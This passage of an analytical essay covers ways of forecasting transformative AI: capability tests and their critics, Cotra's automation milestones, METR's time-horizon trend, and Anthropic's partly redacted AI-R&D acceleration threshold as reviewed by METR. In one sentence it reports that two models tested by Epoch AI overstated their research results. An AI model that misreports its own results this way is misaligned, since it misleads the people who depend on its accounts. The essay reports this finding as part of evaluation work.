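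Jones and Bergen's experiment did not settle the first criterion either, because it used ordinary judges, whereas the Loebner Prize used experts. The prize no longer exists. A related question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), resolved as "Ambiguous". If people dispute whether a system qualifies for the main question, the rules copied in Metaculus (2023) call for a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts picked by the author.

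In late October 2026 the question was still open, and the median forecast on Metaculus was 3 September 2027. An earlier median, 18 October 2025, had already passed. The forecast had moved only six weeks closer in a year, although AI had saturated ARC-AGI-3 in that time. Forecasters thought there was at least a one in four chance that the milestone had already happened, since they put a quarter of the probability on dates before 23 September 2026. A past date was still possible because the question resolves to the day when developers first described the winning system, even if the judging comes later. Four detailed criteria were not enough to pass the agreement test, perhaps because someone has to test the same system on all four and developers have little reason to.

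### The case against capability milestones

In 2021, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues criticised benchmarks that claim to measure general ability. Jones and Bergen cite them among critics who worry that high scores can come from memorised answers or shortcuts. Any benchmark is a list of tasks that somebody chose, and calling it general does not show what a system can do outside those tasks.

A better benchmark could at least partly answer that criticism. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more radical criticism, which would apply even to a perfect test. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, which had undeniably exploded and changed the world at once. They expect that people could doubt whether AGI had arrived, and that it would not change the world immediately.

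Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI affects the economy only when people adopt it, which requires useful products, trained workers, reorganised companies and new laws. Electricity and computing took decades to spread, and even during the industrial revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. They also distinguish a system's capability (what it can do) from its power (what people allow it to do). An AI system might be brilliant at medicine and still be unable to replace a medical researcher, because society would not let it experiment on people. On this view, whether a system will transform society is still undecided when it is released, so no test at that point could reveal it. A company's announcement of AGI, such as Brockman's remark, would then give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

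The argument is strongest for changes that require millions of organisations to alter their habits, and weaker where one organisation is enough, as when a company uses its own AI to develop the next model. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this could accelerate progress without limit, but they concede that they could be wrong and that early warning systems for such acceleration are important.

If adoption takes decades, as they argue, a capability milestone comes decades before its main effects. That would be an excellent lead time, though they don't draw this conclusion. Their remaining objection is that too much happens between capability and impact for one to predict the other. This is a good reason not to reorganise an economy because of a test score, but policymakers still have reason to take precautions, many of which are easiest when there is plenty of time.

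### Measuring automation instead

Forecasters who care about impact could measure it directly, through the paid work that AI completes, the output of the people who use it, or the jobs that disappear. These measures can differ greatly from test scores. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an October 2026 Ars Technica report on a study of AI coding agents. The study found that the agents produce more code but not more finished software, because people have to review the code and cannot keep up. The agents' impact would therefore look much larger if measured in lines of code than in finished programs.

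Finished programs are closer to what people care about, but they may give a late warning. Suppose a team's reviewers can check ten changes a day. The team will release ten a day whether its agents write ten or a hundred. If AI then becomes reliable enough to do the reviewing, releases could jump to a hundred, with no sign of this in the earlier release figures. Productivity statistics for a whole economy would probably change later still, for the reason Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone gave about electricity.

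In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposes milestones that lie between test scores and economic statistics. Cotra asks how much output a field would lose if all the people in it stopped working. In farming, the answer has always been 100%, because tractors do nothing without people. In the invented example below, a field produces 100 units when people and AI work together.

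| Milestone | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy: AI alone can produce something | 5 | 50 |
| Parity: losing AI hurts more than losing people | 45 | 40 |
| Supremacy: output rises when people leave | 105 | 20 |

AI has already reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner is only a hindrance. Cotra applies the three levels to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants, because these two fields are likely to determine how fast the others advance. In April 2026 she thought that AI research would stop within weeks without people. But she would not have been totally shocked to learn that adequacy had already arrived. She expected it within a couple of years, and parity perhaps a couple of years after that. *Hurtling through 2026*, her August review of ten shorter-range predictions, reports that some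 had already proved too cautious.

These milestones do well on the evidence test, because AI research continuing without people would be much stronger evidence that radical change is close than a perfect score on a puzzle. They do badly on agreement, because no company will stop its researchers' work to check whether AI can continue without them. Cotra points out that adequacy may pass unnoticed, since nobody would hand research to AI that can barely do it. This makes the earliest of her warnings the hardest to see. A company could partly test for these milestones by giving agents a real project for a month without human help. Estimates by the evaluator METR of how much AI speeds up AI research also provide partial evidence.

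### False alarms and slow events

AI has passed several famous tests, and most people's lives have not changed beyond recognition. A test counts as a false alarm only if the event it was meant to warn of fails to follow within a stated period, and most of the people who proposed these tests stated no period. The closest thing to one is a forecast by Metaculus users. In October 2026, their median forecast for the gap between weakly general AI and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was 28.1 months, but half of the probability lay outside the range from 8 to 117 months.

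The longer the delay someone expected between a milestone and transformation, the less two years without transformation should change their view. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of being a true warning, and that a true warning means transformation is equally likely to come at any time in the next three years. After two years without it, the chance that the warning was true falls to 25%. If the period is 20 years instead, the chance falls only to 47%. People who share Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption takes decades therefore can't learn much from how little has happened so far.

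Other evidence could show sooner whether the tests were true warnings or false alarms. If they were true warnings, the systems that passed them should also do well on new tests that their developers could not prepare for. The best models did this on successive versions of ARC-AGI, although Inkling 2 Small did not. Human work should also limit software production less, so that the number of finished programs grows along with the amount of code, and agents should be able to work on real projects for longer without help. If test scores keep rising for several more years but companies still need as many people for each finished product, the tests were probably false alarms.

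## 2025–2026: trends, pre-set thresholds and the time they give

A passed test doesn't show when AI will reach the next level, but a trend can be used to predict when, if it continues. Some AI companies have also promised to act when their models reach a capability level set in advance.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR has people with relevant expertise do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. They do well on short tasks and worse on long ones, so METR fits a falling curve to the results and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A simple version of the curve is:

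chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *s* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If *s* is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour one. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably complete tasks that take a person four hours, or that the model itself takes four hours.

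In March 2025 the leading model had a horizon of about an hour, and the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's graph of this trend spread well beyond specialists. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a Google DeepMind engineer wrote that it first introduced many people to the idea that AI would matter a great deal. METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

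These figures give a rough estimate of lead time. A working month is about 160 hours, which is 5.9 times the 27-hour horizon, or 2.6 doublings. Requiring 80% success instead of 50%, as in the second row below, adds two doublings, again with *s* at 1.

| Target | Doublings needed | At 7 months each | At 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of month-long tasks | 2.6 | 18 months | 9 months |
| 80% of month-long tasks | 4.6 | 32 months | 16 months |

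AI would complete half of month-long tasks by about May 2028 on the old trend and by August 2027 on the new one. A government that needs a year to pass a law would have enough time on the old trend but not on the new one.

### How far the trend can be trusted

The current estimates depend most on the longest tasks, for which METR has few human timings. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, 31 of the 228 tasks were at least eight hours long, but people had done only five of those, and METR estimated the times for the rest. Even if every long task really took half as long as METR thinks, the forecast date would move by only one doubling time.

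An error in the doubling time matters more, and the doubling time depends on the choice of tasks. In the January revision, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because METR had changed the tasks. One horizon estimate for GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729, a range of about two doublings.

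Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. A month later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecast was too low. The November figure of 27 hours comes from harder tasks, so it is hard to compare with the earlier estimate. It is close to her original forecast but cannot settle whether she was right. The rise from 12 to 27 hours is little more than one doubling in about nine months, which would be slower than the old trend if the figures were comparable.

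Timing more people would help, but it is expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. If the horizon doubles every few months, new tasks may become too easy soon after METR pays for them.

A deeper objection is that AI improves fastest on tasks with checkable answers, since developers can train a model by automatically rewarding correct ones. Much research is harder to check, and it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's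 staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. To get comparable figures, he converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons. At 80% success, these were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI had measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam discusses several replies, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some real tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could explain much of the gap, because if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect system would score no more than 80%.

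If the gap stayed at 33-fold, or about five doublings, AI would reach any given horizon on real work about 18 months later than on METR's tasks, at the new rate. The trend would still be a useful warning. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If the gap keeps widening, the chart can't be used to predict when AI will reach a given horizon in practice. Four months of data from one company are too few to establish whether the gap will keep widening.

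### Why companies set thresholds in advance

Unlike a trend, a capability threshold comes with a commitment to act. It is a level of AI ability, set in advance, at which a company or government has said it will take certain steps. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published policies that use such thresholds. They resemble the alarm that Grace recommended building, because a company can choose its precautions before it has a valuable product to protect. Advocates also expect thresholds to give timely warning, because developers can test a model before release and set the threshold below the level they consider dangerous.

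The margin has to cover the progress AI makes between assessments. Anthropic issued risk reports in February and August 2026, six months apart. In six months, a time horizon grows 1.8-fold if it doubles every seven months and 3.2-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months. A company that feared a 100-hour horizon and checked twice a year would need a threshold of about 55 hours in the first case and just over 30 hours in the second. If progress speeds up, a margin that was adequate when the company wrote its policy can become too small.

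### Anthropic's threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what the company's February report said about this risk. METR agreed that the models of the time posed a very low risk of catastrophe, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

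A version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July covers that possibility. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases it, the threshold has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The automation of research by AI, and not growth in computing power or other inputs, plausibly explains the increase.

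In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that a confidential version of the company's risk report, which METR read, expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

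That review came out on 5 November, along with a larger investigation. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. The work took eleven weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

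Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the calculation that METR could publish. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

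Readers could not check most of the case for these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That danger is real, and Cremer and Whittlestone had the same worry about their maps. But the redactions leave the public to trust METR's judgment, and METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

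The next day Cotra, who works at METR but had not taken part in the investigation or seen the unredacted report, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She also argued that doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling researchers' productivity. AI progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase takes four to nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which led her to a very uncertain estimate of about ten times the labour.

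Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, which fits. However, METR had warned in its May review that answers to surveys of this kind tend to be poorly calibrated, so the agreement between the two numbers is weaker support than it looks.

Anthropic's own statements changed within days. Shortly before METR published, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it said in the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think this model had met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. On 10 November, it said in an amended prospectus that the company had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging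 Indicators* that the last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the research.

Counting a company's expectations lengthens the lead time, because the company does not have to wait until the acceleration is beyond doubt. But it makes agreement harder, since outsiders can't check expectations against a test result, and it gives the company discretion over the date the threshold is met. Cotra thought the evidence of the past year showed that the threshold had been crossed, while Anthropic said it was met only on the basis of a forecast.

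Anthropic responded by letting outside evaluators in and telling investors that it had met the threshold. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called on the AI industry in September to improve its models more slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October prospectus that the company would host embedded evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. He also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. On this reading, Anthropic's business plan is to bring about the event that the threshold warns about, which gives the company a strong reason to keep going after the warning.

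### Forecasters were surprised too

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid progress, changed its forecasts because of METR's finding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold (two to the power of 0.8, for the 80% that METR attributed to AI). Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. All the forecasters now thought a company would probably have AI researchers good enough to replace its human ones at some point in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this a 50% chance before 2029.

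When an outcome seems to happen after a model gave it less than a 4% chance, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. METR's range starts at a speed-up of 1.3, which would have needed much less explanation. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The forecasters took the measurement seriously and looked for faults in their model. If they were right to do so, a threshold based on their August forecasts would have given almost no lead time.

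Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, provides contrary evidence. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results.

Both findings can be true. AI could greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people still supply most of the new ideas. Anthropic's staff may also use stronger models than the ones Epoch AI tested. But if people still have to supply the ideas, they will eventually limit the pace, and the acceleration may level off instead of compounding. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives another reason for caution, because the three measures on which it found faster progress were concentrated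 in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Mowshowitz writes that METR reported no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so the public cannot see the evidence behind that conclusion.

### What governments have to go on

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". They may impose useless or harmful rules if they act early on weak evidence, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprotected when the harm comes. METR's chart is one of the report's key references, according to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

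The dilemma is less severe for precautions that cost little. The invented milestones from the beginning raised the chance of transformation within five years to 27% in the weaker case and 69% in the stronger. If a precaution helps only when transformation is near, it is worth taking at 27% if the harm it would then prevent is at least 3.7 times its cost, and at 69% if that harm is at least 1.4 times its cost. A rule that companies must report how fast their internal models are improving could easily meet the 3.7 threshold. A halt to AI development would cost far more, so it would have to prevent far more harm. The *International AI Safety Report* leaves such choices to governments and does not specify which evidence should lead to which measure.

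In June 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its AI Capability Indicators, which are closer to a measure that officials without technical training can understand. They rate AI on nine scales, including language, problem solving, creativity and the handling of objects. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth corresponds to full human ability. The first ratings put AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale, with language at 3 and problem solving at 2. The separate ratings show that AI can be strong in one area and weak in another.

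The scales are less useful as an alarm. The first ratings described AI as it stood in late 2024, about seven months before they were published. In that time, METR's horizon would double once at the old rate and almost twice at the new one. A rating of 2 for problem solving would also have given little warning that AI would be helping to solve open problems in mathematics by 2026. Because the scales have only five levels, a system can improve a great deal without its rating changing. The levels do not commit governments to any action, although governments could attach their own measures to them.

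Faster updates would also need to cover unreleased models. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who argues that the acceleration is visible only when companies' stronger internal models are included. Officials would need data on those models to be warned in time to act, but the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz wants legislators to read METR's full report, including the parts Anthropic redacted.
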